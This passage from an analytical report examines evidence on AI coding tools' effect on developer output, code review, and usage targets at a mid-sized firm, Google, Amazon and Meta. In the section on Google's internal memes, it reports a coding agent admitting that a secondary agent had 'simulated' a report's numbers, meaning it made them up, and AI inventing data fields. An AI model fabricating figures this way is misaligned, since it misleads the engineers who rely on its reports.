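The rest of the doubling occurred among both users and non-users in the same months, mostly in early 2026, so comparing the two groups cancels it out, whatever its cause. AI may still have caused some of it. The company had introduced AI reviewers that handled everyone's PRs, and 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had opened at least one PR that the company labelled as AI-written. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09, and that their data can't narrow that range.

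Even the lower end of that range depends on the method. The standard calculation can be wrong when a gain grows over time, because it compares late adopters partly with early adopters, whose output AI is already raising. Two newer methods compare adopters only with people who haven't started yet and give smaller, less certain results.

| Method | Output with AI, compared with output without it |
|---|---|
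| Single step at first use, with one adjustment for the period after the order | 1.42 times |
| Single step, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 1.22 times |
| Single step, imputation method | 1.14 times, borderline significance |
| Single step, Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 1.18 times, not significant |
| First use plus accumulated use, with an adjustment for every calendar month | 1.46 times at April 2026 usage |

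The single-step figures are averages over the whole period, so they should be lower than the last figure, which describes the end of the period. He and his colleagues also argue that the newer methods understate the effect. Almost everyone had adopted AI by early 2026, which left only a small comparison group, and that group's output was rising too.

That is plausible, but the 1.46 then depends heavily on accumulated use, and developers who produce more code for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written code. He and colleagues say they trust the direction of this part more than its size. A gain of around 20% has better support than one of 46%, though the larger figure may well be right.

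Gains also varied widely among users at the same company with the same unlimited access. The quarter who relied on AI most heavily roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing.

He and colleagues sorted developers by how much they ended up using the tools. A developer with plenty of suitable work would both use AI heavily and open a lot of PRs, so the result doesn't show that a light user could triple their output by using AI more. The gain was more closely related to how much developers used the tools than to how many months they had had them, which made little difference.

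The estimated gain was 27% for ordinary engineers and around 40% for more senior ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Managers gained the most, at 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again.

### Did developers pad the count?

Developers who know that their company counts PRs have a reason to produce more of them without doing more work. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were doing this.

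Output rose by only about 10% across the board after the emailed order. The larger gains came later, as individuals took up AI, whereas padding in response to the email should have started soon after it and shown up among everyone.

The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, whereas splitting work into smaller PRs would have made them shorter. But AI tools tend to write long-winded code, so more lines may not mean more work. The evidence against splitting is also weaker for AI's part in the increase than for the company as a whole. After an adjustment for each calendar month, developers opened about 15% more PRs once they used AI, but the rise in the number of lines they changed was too small to distinguish from zero.

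Among developers using AI at the April 2026 level, PRs for new features grew 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, while maintenance work such as updating dependencies grew 1.9-fold, about the same as PRs overall, so developers did not fill their quota with trivial chores. The researchers had to classify PRs mainly by title and couldn't place a third of them. They also couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones that AI had introduced. In the week after one of their AI-written PRs, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a PR for a bug fix, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

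Longer hours explain a little of the gain. Developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

These checks make deliberate padding unlikely as the main explanation, but they can't show whether customers wanted the additional features.

### The reviewers

Pull requests at the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Microsoft's .NET team had faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

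The company coped mainly by automating code review. The share of PRs that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. As before, people approved about half of PRs without commenting.

People were reviewing more PRs in absolute terms. For every 100 PRs before the order, there were about 310 by April 2026. Going by the percentages, humans looked at 89 of the original 100 and roughly 210 of the 310, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that went through without any human review also rose, from about 11 to about 100.

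After the first human review, AI-written PRs also took about 20% longer to reach a decision than other PRs of similar size by the same author. They drew slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came from reviewers having too much to read rather than authors redoing their work.

The available measures of quality hardly changed. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of PRs than before. Developers who used AI made about 1.4 times as many reverts at April 2026 usage, but they also made 1.8 times as many PRs. The share of PRs that were merged fell from 91% to 85%.

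He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data support little more than that. As the .NET record showed, counting reverts misses faults that a later change repairs. Faults may also go unnoticed for longer if fewer people read the code.

Reviewers at a much larger company have described the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They don't name the company, but it appears to be Microsoft, where three of the four authors work and the fourth was an intern.

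Of the respondents who could compare the present with the time before AI, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Overly large PRs had become more common for 60% and less common for 13%. Nearly half said it had become more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to. Authors who couldn't explain their own changes had become more common for 49% and less common for 26%. One interviewee said of authors in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

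This is the behaviour Glyph complained about, though it may be less common than the interviews suggest. Interviewees complained of authors who ignored their comments or didn't respect their time, but in the broader survey more people said these problems had decreased than said they had increased. Developers with the heaviest review loads may see the worst of it.

Most respondents had tried using AI to review, 78% thought it improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it made them faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because people turn to AI review when they already have too much to read. More than half also said the AI's comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time.

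Among respondents, 71% said that with AI catching small mistakes, their reviews now dealt more with design and purpose. But 62% thought reviewing had become less of an opportunity to teach, and 56% found it more draining than before.

When Newman and colleagues asked what helped most, respondents often chose having authors check their own pull requests before requesting review. This returns the work of checking to the person who decided to use the tool and who can best judge whether it was worth using.

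### Old code and new code

AI helped much less in the older parts of the mid-sized company's software. He and colleagues found that output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% rise was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases was. The older code includes a core that the company began in 2012 in the programming language Ruby, while much of the newer code is in TypeScript, Python and Go, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from age and how much from technology.

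The developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed suggested why the age of software might matter. Old software often contains two or three ways of doing the same thing, because a team adopted a better one and never finished replacing the others. Engineers on the team know which to copy. A coding agent sees all of them and may copy the one the team is trying to remove, which makes it slightly more common and more likely to mislead the agent next time. One interviewee worked in repositories with more than 22,000 projects, where an agent may never find the example it should follow.

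METR's trial fits this pattern, since it found a slowdown on old projects. But the developers also knew their code very well, so it is hard to tell whether the slowdown came from the projects' age or the developers' familiarity with them.

The .NET record fits less well because agent-written PRs did not consistently succeed more often in newer repositories, although people may have spent longer getting changes ready to merge in the older ones.

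### From more code to more software

Many steps remain between a pull request and software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tried to trace the gains beyond pull requests, using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, to avoid comparing them with people who were also using AI undetected.

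The table gives the increases about five to seven months after adoption. "Supervised" agents work alongside the developer, and "autonomous" ones work alone and return a finished change.

| Measure | Code completion | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
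| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues round these sums to get their headline results: AI raises coding activity, measured in commits, by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. The columns cover partly different people, since those in the first took up code completion in 2022 and those in the others began using agents in 2025. The sums are therefore a rough guide to scale rather than an increase observed in any one developer.

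The percentages also average over individuals, so developers who had done very little before count as much as full-time professionals. With supervised agents, commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. Engineers at large companies are probably more like the most active quarter.

Developers often adopt a new tool when they start a new project, which could inflate all of these figures. To estimate by how much, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers showed no lasting increase in commits, while developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting increase of 23%. That is well below the 109% for supervised agents but comparable to the gains further down the table.

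The increases shrink at each stage because people still have to do part of the work there. Someone has to decide what belongs in a change, review it, and judge when a product is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a formula from economics. If the material arriving at a stage grows by a factor *A*, and people do the same amount of work there as before, their best-fitting version gives the growth in that stage's output as

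1 / ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)

Doubling the amount of code (*A* = 2) raises the next stage's output by 43% and the output of the stage after that by 25%. Even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

They fitted this formula to code completion, which helps only with typing. It greatly underestimates the growth in commits and pull requests with supervised agents, because agents also do some of the later work. The limits therefore move as companies automate more stages. The mid-sized company moved one when it let AI reviewers take over from people.

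App stores provide some evidence of what happens after release. Developers added about 100,000 new apps to Apple's App Store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000, and a long decline on Google Play ended.

People didn't use new apps more. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or good ones may be taking longer to find an audience, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

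The store figures are also limited evidence about large technology companies, whose engineers mostly improve existing products or build internal systems. That work doesn't count as a new app. Demirer and colleagues also left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, because these often come preinstalled on phones and computers.

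## Google: the 75% figure and the quarrel of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Nine days earlier Steve Yegge, a former Google engineer, had written that Google was no further ahead in adopting AI than the tractor maker John Deere. Neither published records comparable to those available for Microsoft, so it takes some work to establish what their claims mean and whether they conflict.

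### From a quarter to three quarters

In October 2024 Pichai told investors that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers reviewed and accepted it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was under pressure to show that its spending on AI was paying off, and Fortune (2024) reported the figure as part of the company's answer. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts the share of new code generated by AI at about 30% in April 2025 and 50% that autumn.

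Google had already published a higher number, though. In June 2024 two of its engineers, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, wrote that AI was completing 50% of code characters. They also gave the counting rule:

share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

The total excludes pasted text. Engineers accepted 37% of suggestions shown for more than 750 milliseconds. Meta's first tool had supplied only 8% of characters a year earlier, measured by a similar rule.

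AI's contribution is very unlikely to have halved between June and October 2024, so Pichai must have been using a different rule. "All new code" may include pasted code and files that other programs generate. If that fully explains the lower figure, there was about as much of this other code as there was code that engineers typed or accepted from the AI. Google hasn't confirmed this explanation. According to *Google’s Gemini Code Assist*, an anonymous critique of the company's claims, Pichai has never publicly defined what counts as AI-generated.

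The 2024 rule also doesn't work for agents, because they edit files directly and there is no suggestion for an engineer to accept. To include agents, Google must have extended or replaced the rule.

In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that "about 50% of our code is written by coding agents", as Computer Weekly reported. She was probably using "agents" loosely, since in April Pichai gave the same 50% as the autumn figure for all AI-generated code and said Google was only now moving to "truly agentic workflows". Taken literally, her figure would leave out code completion, and AI's total share would have been higher.

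| Date | Who gave the figure | What it describes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Two Google engineers | Characters typed or accepted in the editor | 50% |
| October 2024 | Pichai | "All new code" | More than 25% |
| April 2025 | Pichai | New code | About 30% |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | "Our code", written by "coding agents" | About 50% |
| April 2026 | Pichai | New code that engineers have approved | 75% |

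The rise from 50% to 75% in about half a year is probably real, since Pichai compared the two figures directly. The apparent tripling since October 2024 is less certain, because the company may have changed its counting rule again since then. Comparing companies is even harder. In *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, Jacobs cites Microsoft's April 2025 estimate that AI wrote 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, and Snap's April 2026 estimate that AI generated at least 65% of its new code.

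### The code that engineers threw away

The approval in "generated by AI and approved by engineers" is a routine step, not a guarantee of quality. Google's review rules require it for nearly every change, so engineers also approved the other 25%.

The 75% figure also leaves out failed attempts, because it counts only approved code. If a team merges 1,000 lines in a week and 750 of them came from AI, the share is 75% whether its agents wrote 800 lines to get those 750 or wrote 7,500 and engineers threw away nine in ten. If Microsoft had published only such a share for its .NET runtime, readers would not have learned that 253 agent pull requests were closed without being merged.

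Verbose code also raises the share. If a team finishes ten features of similar size and AI writes five of them using three times as many lines as a person would, AI has written 75% of the code but only half of the features. Google's engineers also use AI to migrate code, for example from an old library to a new one, and a single mechanical migration can change thousands of lines.

Pichai's estimate of the gain in speed was much smaller. In mid-2025 he said that AI had increased the company's engineering velocity by 10%, according to *Google's Gemini Code Assist*. That is about what one would expect if AI then generated around 30% of new code. If engineers spend 40% of their week writing code, as assumed above, and AI did 30% of that writing instantly, they would save 12% of the week and get about 14% more done, though checking the AI's work would use up some of that gain. The same calculation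 with 75% gives a gain of 43% before checking.

In April 2026 Pichai gave a more impressive example, saying that agents and engineers working together had completed a complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check". Even if this one is accurate, it may not be typical, because Pichai chose it and migrations can suit agents unusually well, as the rewrite of Bun did.

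### The quarrel

Yegge worked at Google for about 13 years and is known among programmers for blunt essays about engineering culture. One of them, an internal memo criticising Google, accidentally became public in 2011. On 13 April 2026 he posted on X about a conversation with a friend who had been a technical director at Google for about 20 years. Willison (2026) quotes the main posts in the exchange that followed.

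According to Yegge, most companies in the industry had the same pattern of adoption. About 20% of engineers were "agentic power users", 60% still used Cursor or a similar chat tool, and 20% refused to use AI at all. His friend had told him that Google did too. Yegge blamed an industry-wide hiring freeze. Hardly anyone had changed jobs for more than 18 months, he wrote, so nobody was arriving from outside to tell Google how far behind it was.

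According to VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back*, the friend also complained that some of Google's engineers couldn't use Claude Code because it counted as "the enemy", and that Gemini, Google's own model, wasn't yet good enough for the most demanding agentic work. The post had 1.9 million views by the next day.

Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, replied that the post didn't match the state of agentic coding at the company, where "over 40K SWEs" (software engineers) used it every week. Osmani listed the custom models, command-line tools and "virtual SWE teams" available to engineers, and added that they could even use Anthropic's models through Vertex, Google's cloud service for AI.

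Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was much ruder, calling the post "completely false and just pure clickbait" and suggesting that Yegge tell his friend to "do some actual work". Hassabis gave no figures, and whether the friend worked hard has no bearing on how many engineers used agents.

Other Google staff reported heavy use around them. Paige Bailey, an engineering lead at DeepMind, said that teams had agents "running 24/7". The software engineer Jaana Dogan wrote that everyone she worked with used Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, "like every second of the day". There is no reason to doubt either of them, but people who build AI tools probably know more heavy users than most of Google's engineers do.

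In January Dogan had also written one of the year's most quoted endorsements of Claude Code, a rival's product. Her team had been trying since the previous year to build a system that coordinates many agents. She gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of the problem and wrote that "it generated what we built last year in an hour" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She said the result was an imperfect toy version, but it evidently astonished her, even as a regular user of Google's own agents.

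Yegge told Hassabis that he wasn't trying to misrepresent anyone. He said the better tests of adoption were how many tokens engineers used and whether agents had replaced their older ways of working, and he offered to retract his criticism if Google could show that its engineers met that standard. Dogan objected to treating "tokens burned" as a measure of productivity, comparing it to judging a great writer by word count. That is a fair objection about productivity, but as a measure of adoption, token use does at least distinguish engineers who occasionally try an agent from those who run several all week.

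A week after the first post, Yegge wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had independently contacted him and broadly confirmed his account. He said they feared that their identities would be published and considered the replies to him bullying.

These messages are weak evidence for the 20–60–20 split. Yegge didn't say how many people had written to him, and those who agreed with him had more reason to write. But the public replies have the opposite bias. Employees could defend Google on X at no risk, but to agree with Yegge there they had to contradict Hassabis in public. Counting the people on each side would therefore reveal very little about Google's engineers.

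One former employee, who spent five years working on organisational change at Google, publicly supported Yegge. *Laggards* (2026), their essay, called the split entirely believable because change there is so hard. This is an informed opinion about the company rather than a count of AI tool users there.

### Both claims could be true

Osmani's figure of 40,000 weekly users and Yegge's split, in which a fifth of engineers refuse AI, can both be correct as long as Google has at least 50,000 software engineers. All 40,000 users would have to be among the 80% who don't refuse AI, and 80% of 50,000 is 40,000.

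Suppose Google has 100,000 engineers. Under Yegge's split, 20,000 would be power users who run agents all the time, and 60,000 would mainly use chat tools. If a third of the second group also start an agent once a week, the company has 40,000 weekly users of agentic coding. That total counts an engineer who has an agent rename a variable once a week the same as one who hasn't written code by hand in months.

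The two categories also overlap. Yegge put people who use "Cursor or equivalent" in the middle group, but Cursor has its own agent. A programmer who mostly chats with such a tool and occasionally lets it edit several files could belong to both Yegge's 60% and Osmani's 40,000.

Even Pichai's 75% is compatible with the split, because heavy users can produce so much more code. Here is how that could work with 100 invented engineers:

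| Group | Engineers | Lines per engineer | Total lines | Lines by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse AI | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Use chat tools for half their code | 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Have agents write everything | 20 | 600 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| All | 100 | – | 20,000 | 15,000 (75%) |

Demirer and colleagues found an average increase in lines of code that was larger than sixfold: 741% after developers adopted supervised agents, although the most active developers probably gained less.

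None of this shows that Yegge was right, since the 40,000 could equally be people who work with agents every day. His claim about the rest of the industry looks especially doubtful, because JetBrains found between May and July that 90% of professional developers used agents at least weekly. A survey taken after the quarrel can't settle what the industry was like in April, but going from 20% power users to 90% weekly users in three months would be remarkable. The survey is also awkward for Osmani if Google had more than about 44,000 software engineers, because its 40,000 weekly users would then be a smaller share than JetBrains found a few weeks later.

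Google could settle most of the dispute with records that it very probably has:

- the total number of software engineers
- the number of days in a month on which each of them ran an agent
- the share of each engineer's merged changes that an agent wrote

The distribution of use among engineers would matter more than the average, which a few heavy users could raise considerably. The friend was wrong if the typical engineer ran agents on most working days and almost everyone ran them at least occasionally, but roughly right if the typical engineer ran them once a week and a fifth never did. Testing whether Google was merely average would require the same records from other companies.

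Light users gained little at the firm that doubled its output. If the same is true elsewhere, a company could have almost all of its engineers using agents weekly and still get most of the benefit from the minority who use them heavily.

### Jokes about the tools

404 Media (2026) reported in June 2026 that it had seen dozens of jokes about AI posted by some employees to Memegen, Google's internal message board for memes. One employee estimated that colleagues had posted from the high hundreds to thousands of them in the past year, and said the number jumped whenever Google announced a product or Jetski, its internal coding tool, broke down.

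The most popular meme in the article, with more than 400 upvotes, showed an employee asking Jetski where the numbers in a report had come from. Jetski replied that a secondary agent had "simulated" them instead of taking them from live systems, meaning that the agent had made them up. Another meme, from the first day of Google's annual developer conference, contrasted AI writing an operating system on stage with AI inventing data fields at the employee's desk.

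A third, about code review, showed the person submitting a huge AI-written change as a dancing Barbie and the reviewers as Oppenheimer staring into the distance.

Four hundred upvotes are about 1% of Osmani's 40,000, but neither number measures what engineers think of the tools. People often make fun of tools they use every day, and the person who reported Jetski's made-up figures was using it. A meme board also overrepresents failures, because people rarely make memes about migrations that go smoothly. The memes are good evidence of what annoys Google's engineers, but they don't reliably show how many would give up the tools.

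One of the employees who spoke to the reporter said that AI had removed the bottleneck in writing code and that "everything else has become the bottleneck", including tests, builds, human review and the systems that store the code. Colleagues were coming to think that Google had built its infrastructure and culture to be "stable and intentionally slow", which made it hard to speed up. This agrees with what reviewers told Newman and colleagues, and with the records of the firm that doubled its output.

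The same employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", that is, to claim that a project would have taken much longer without AI. The employee said that AI could easily generate 100 tasks, but that finishing the job still needed people and took as long as before. METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, even when nobody rewards a high estimate. Estimates like these deserve even less trust if Google's managers want to see large savings.

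Another employee said that managers were putting AI projects first and had cancelled a testing project in favour of one about agents. This person felt burnt out and was applying for other jobs. The complaint is about managers' priorities rather than how well the agents work.

A Google spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages its engineers to "vigorously test and critique" its internal tools, considers that feedback vital, and refines the tools in response. The spokesperson also said that people have to stay involved to provide oversight and expertise. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't dispute any of the specific complaints.

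### Who was allowed to use Claude

The claims Yegge's friend made about the tools were better supported. The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg story published ten days after Yegge's post, reported that Google barred most employees from using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex because of security concerns. Employees could request an exception if they had a business case. Some DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including people working on Gemini.

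Osmani's remark about Vertex doesn't contradict this. Vertex gives engineers access to Anthropic's models, but not to the harness that comes with Claude Code.

Current and former employees and executives told Bloomberg anonymously that some engineers preferred Claude Code to Google's tools. The sources were more worried about engineers who were "struggling to adopt AI coding at all". Their account supports Yegge's claim that a group at Google lagged behind, but it doesn't show how large the group was, and Yegge and Bloomberg may have had some of the same sources.

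The story also suggests why an engineer might lag behind in using AI without refusing to use it. Google had half a dozen coding products under different names. Kathy Korevec, who ran one of them before leaving for OpenAI that month, complained of "parallel tools" and "overlapping surfaces". A former employee said that engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into capacity limits because teams were competing for computing power, even though managers considered AI use in performance reviews. An engineer could therefore get a poor review for low use caused by those limits.

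Some of the resistance came from senior engineers who were exacting about code quality. Former employees said these engineers clashed with AI researchers who wanted to move as fast as possible. Google uses code review mainly to keep code understandable for years, so the engineers were defending an official policy.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had seen "tremendous adoption" of its internal tools, but it was merging them under Antigravity. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026) reported that Google was also setting up a "strike team" because it thought Anthropic's coding models were better than comparable versions of Gemini. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* described tension between the "Claude haves and have-nots", because the company was pushing everyone to use more AI but giving only some employees the tool that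 many wanted.

On an earnings call in July, Pichai conceded part of the point, naming "coding and agentic coding" as an area in which Google needed to improve, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

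In September Google opened Claude Opus 5 to engineers throughout the company, who use it through Antigravity, each with a quota. In *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*, Abdullahi (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed engineers could use selected outside models for specialised work, while Gemini remained the default. IT之家's *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026), a Chinese report on the same change, adds that some employees had been frustrated with Gemini's limits, and that pressure to work faster with AI had made this worse. It also mentions Google's plan to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic.

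The change suggests that the friend had a real grievance in April, since five months later the company removed much of its cause. It doesn't show whether 20% of Google's engineers ever refused to use AI. Engineers' use of the two models could become better evidence of how they rate them than memes or executives' posts. Total use won't be a fair comparison, because Gemini is the default and Claude is rationed, but the number of engineers who use up their Claude quota, and what they do next, would be informative.

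## Amazon and Meta: usage targets and their revision

Amazon and Meta set numerical targets for their engineers' use of AI, whereas Pichai's 75% described what Google's engineers had already done. Within months, executives at Amazon and Meta were also telling people not to use AI just for the sake of it.

### The goals

By October 2025 Vishal Shah, the vice president in charge of Meta's metaverse products, had told programmers to use AI to work five times as fast, writing "Think 5X, not 5%" in a message that 404 Media obtained. Fortune (2026) reported that Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. Individual groups at Meta then set their own targets. The figures below come from Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* and Republic World's *After 700 Layoffs at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg Now Sets Bizarre Targets*.

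The goals for Amazon's retail division come from an internal document that Business Insider obtained. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) and People Matters describe it. The weekly goal comes from Tilo's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

| Who | Period | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, core product teams | Late 2025 | About 55% of code changes AI-assisted |
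| Meta, core product teams | Late 2025 | 80% of mid-level to senior engineers using AI tools |
| Meta, Scalable Machine Learning | February 2026 | 50–80% of code AI-assisted |
| Meta, Creation | First half of 2026 | 65% of engineers writing more than 75% of their committed code with AI |
| Amazon, all developers | 2026 | More than 80% using AI every week |
| Amazon, retail teams | 2026 | 80% of more than 2,100 teams adopting "AI-native" practices |
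| Amazon, retail teams | 2026 | Most teams releasing software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams producing ten times as much |

The Creation goal looks the most demanding of Meta's, but it allows a lot of hand-written code. If every engineer wrote the same amount, the group could just meet the goal with 49% of its code written with AI, with 65% of engineers slightly over 75% and the rest at zero. Meta may also have counted code written with some AI help, which JetBrains kept separate from code that agents generated in full.

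A senior engineering manager in the machine learning group wrote about the group's goal, "We are not tracking this via metrics." Engineers have little reason to inflate their numbers when a goal isn't measured, but nobody can tell whether they have reached it.

By February, about 60% of Amazon's retail teams had adopted the new practices. The retail division tracked weekly deployments (releases of code to live systems) per engineer, monthly users of the tools, and a "Value Deriving Event", which counted how often engineers produced output or gave feedback using AI. As described, this measure might have counted negative feedback too.

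### "You're doing something incorrectly"

Amazon's engineers felt pressure before these goals became public. In May 2025 some of them told the New York Times that managers had raised expectations and shortened deadlines over the previous year. One said a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready within days, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. The following month chief executive Andy Jassy wrote to all staff that people who embraced AI would be "well-positioned to have high impact". Fortune (2025) noted that he also expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce.

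That October, an Amazon software engineer who wasn't authorised to speak publicly told NPR that management encouraged people to use AI in every part of their work, even where it had no obvious use, and expected it to make them more efficient. "If you're not, then you're doing something incorrectly," the engineer said in the interview, which appears in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*.

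If managers do reason like this, no result can count against the tool, because they take any time saved as evidence that it works and blame any time lost on how the engineer used it. Engineers do sometimes use these tools badly, as when Microsoft's .NET team gave an agent tasks without access to the packages it needed. But METR's first trial found a slowdown among skilled developers, and previous experience with the tool made no clear difference.

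The same engineer also said that a very senior colleague, enthusiastic about AI, had tried to finish a complicated project quickly and alone with AI tools. The tools produced a "messy blob of code" that didn't work and that nobody understood, and the engineer was now redoing the project by hand.

This account comes from one anonymous software engineer out of thousands at Amazon. The engineer added that the effect on people's work and promotions varied between parts of the company. Amazon spokesperson Tom Parnell told NPR that the company did not mandate AI use and that engineers said in surveys that the tools saved them time. He couldn't give the share of engineers who regularly used the tools.

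A company can set a goal of 80% without requiring anyone to use AI, since a fifth of its developers could ignore AI and it would still meet the goal. The goal feels less voluntary on a team at 70%, where the manager has to persuade more developers to use AI.

### Tokenmaxxing

Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, reported in February that Meta had made AI use a formal part of performance reviews. An engineering manager there told Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, that managers could see each engineer's token use in the meetings where they compared staff and settled ratings (Orosz, 2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*). Managers considered token use only alongside an engineer's results. They saw someone with little apparent impact and low token use as a blatant low performer, while very high use counted further in favour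 of someone with outstanding results.

Under those rules an engineer has little to lose by using more tokens. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When nobody rewards token use, engineers mostly use tokens for work, so a high count is some evidence that a person has put AI to use. Once managers reward the count, it becomes weaker evidence, because engineers can raise it without doing any more work. By the spring of 2026 people were calling this practice "tokenmaxxing".

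Tokens are particularly easy to waste because the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far each time an agent takes a step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, an invented figure. Over 20 steps the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 420,000 tokens, and over 40 steps it processes 1,640,000. An agent that needs twice as many steps to finish the same task therefore uses almost four times as many tokens. An engineer who writes clear prompts and has a good test suite could rank well below a colleague in token use because the colleague's agent takes many unproductive steps, even if neither is trying to cheat.

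An internal Amazon leaderboard, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity in Kiro, the company's AI tool for developers. Some staff set agents to work on pointless tasks to raise their rank. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon closed the leaderboard in May 2026, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The company said the leaderboard had been a trial version and was never a formal or approved tool.

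Meta had a similar leaderboard, Claudeonomics, which an employee had built and which gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". It went offline in April, two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Fortune that the employee had decided to take it down and that the company had not asked them to. Meta also had a separate, official dashboard of engineers' token use.

Both companies could fairly say that the leaderboards weren't their policy. But employees compete for rank if they think it might matter to their manager, and at Meta they had good reason to think so. A leaderboard also encourages more waste than a weekly usage goal does. Someone who uses AI on Monday has met the weekly goal and has no reason to run another agent on Tuesday just to meet it, whereas on a leaderboard the extra use can still raise their rank.

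### Meta stops counting

*Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the reversal, describes a June memo to about 6,000 employees, which warned that internal AI costs were running into the billions. Meta planned to introduce budgets from 2027. It had used 73.7 trillion tokens in a little over 30 days, but nobody has published how much of that was waste. If the total covers the whole company, which had roughly 72,000 employees left after laying off 8,000 in May, it comes to more than 30 million tokens per person per day.

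Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had by then written to staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". (Reports date that memo to April or June.) In another internal post, in early June, he gave figures for what the extra code had achieved. Reuters published them in August with two others, and Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, lists all four as changes from the year before:

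| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

A 220% increase means Meta made 3.2 times as many code changes as the year before, or about 2.4 times as many per feature. The comparison is rough because infrastructure work often isn't meant to produce a visible feature. Still, the result resembles the pattern Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub, where the gains shrank at each step towards a release.

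Major incidents rose by 40%, but incidents per code change fell by more than half, and incidents per new feature hardly changed. If agents split the same work into more and smaller changes, incidents per change would fall even if the code were no more reliable, so incidents per feature would be the more informative measure. The average incident also took about 20% more staff time to fix, perhaps because people now repair code they didn't write, or because the incidents were worse.

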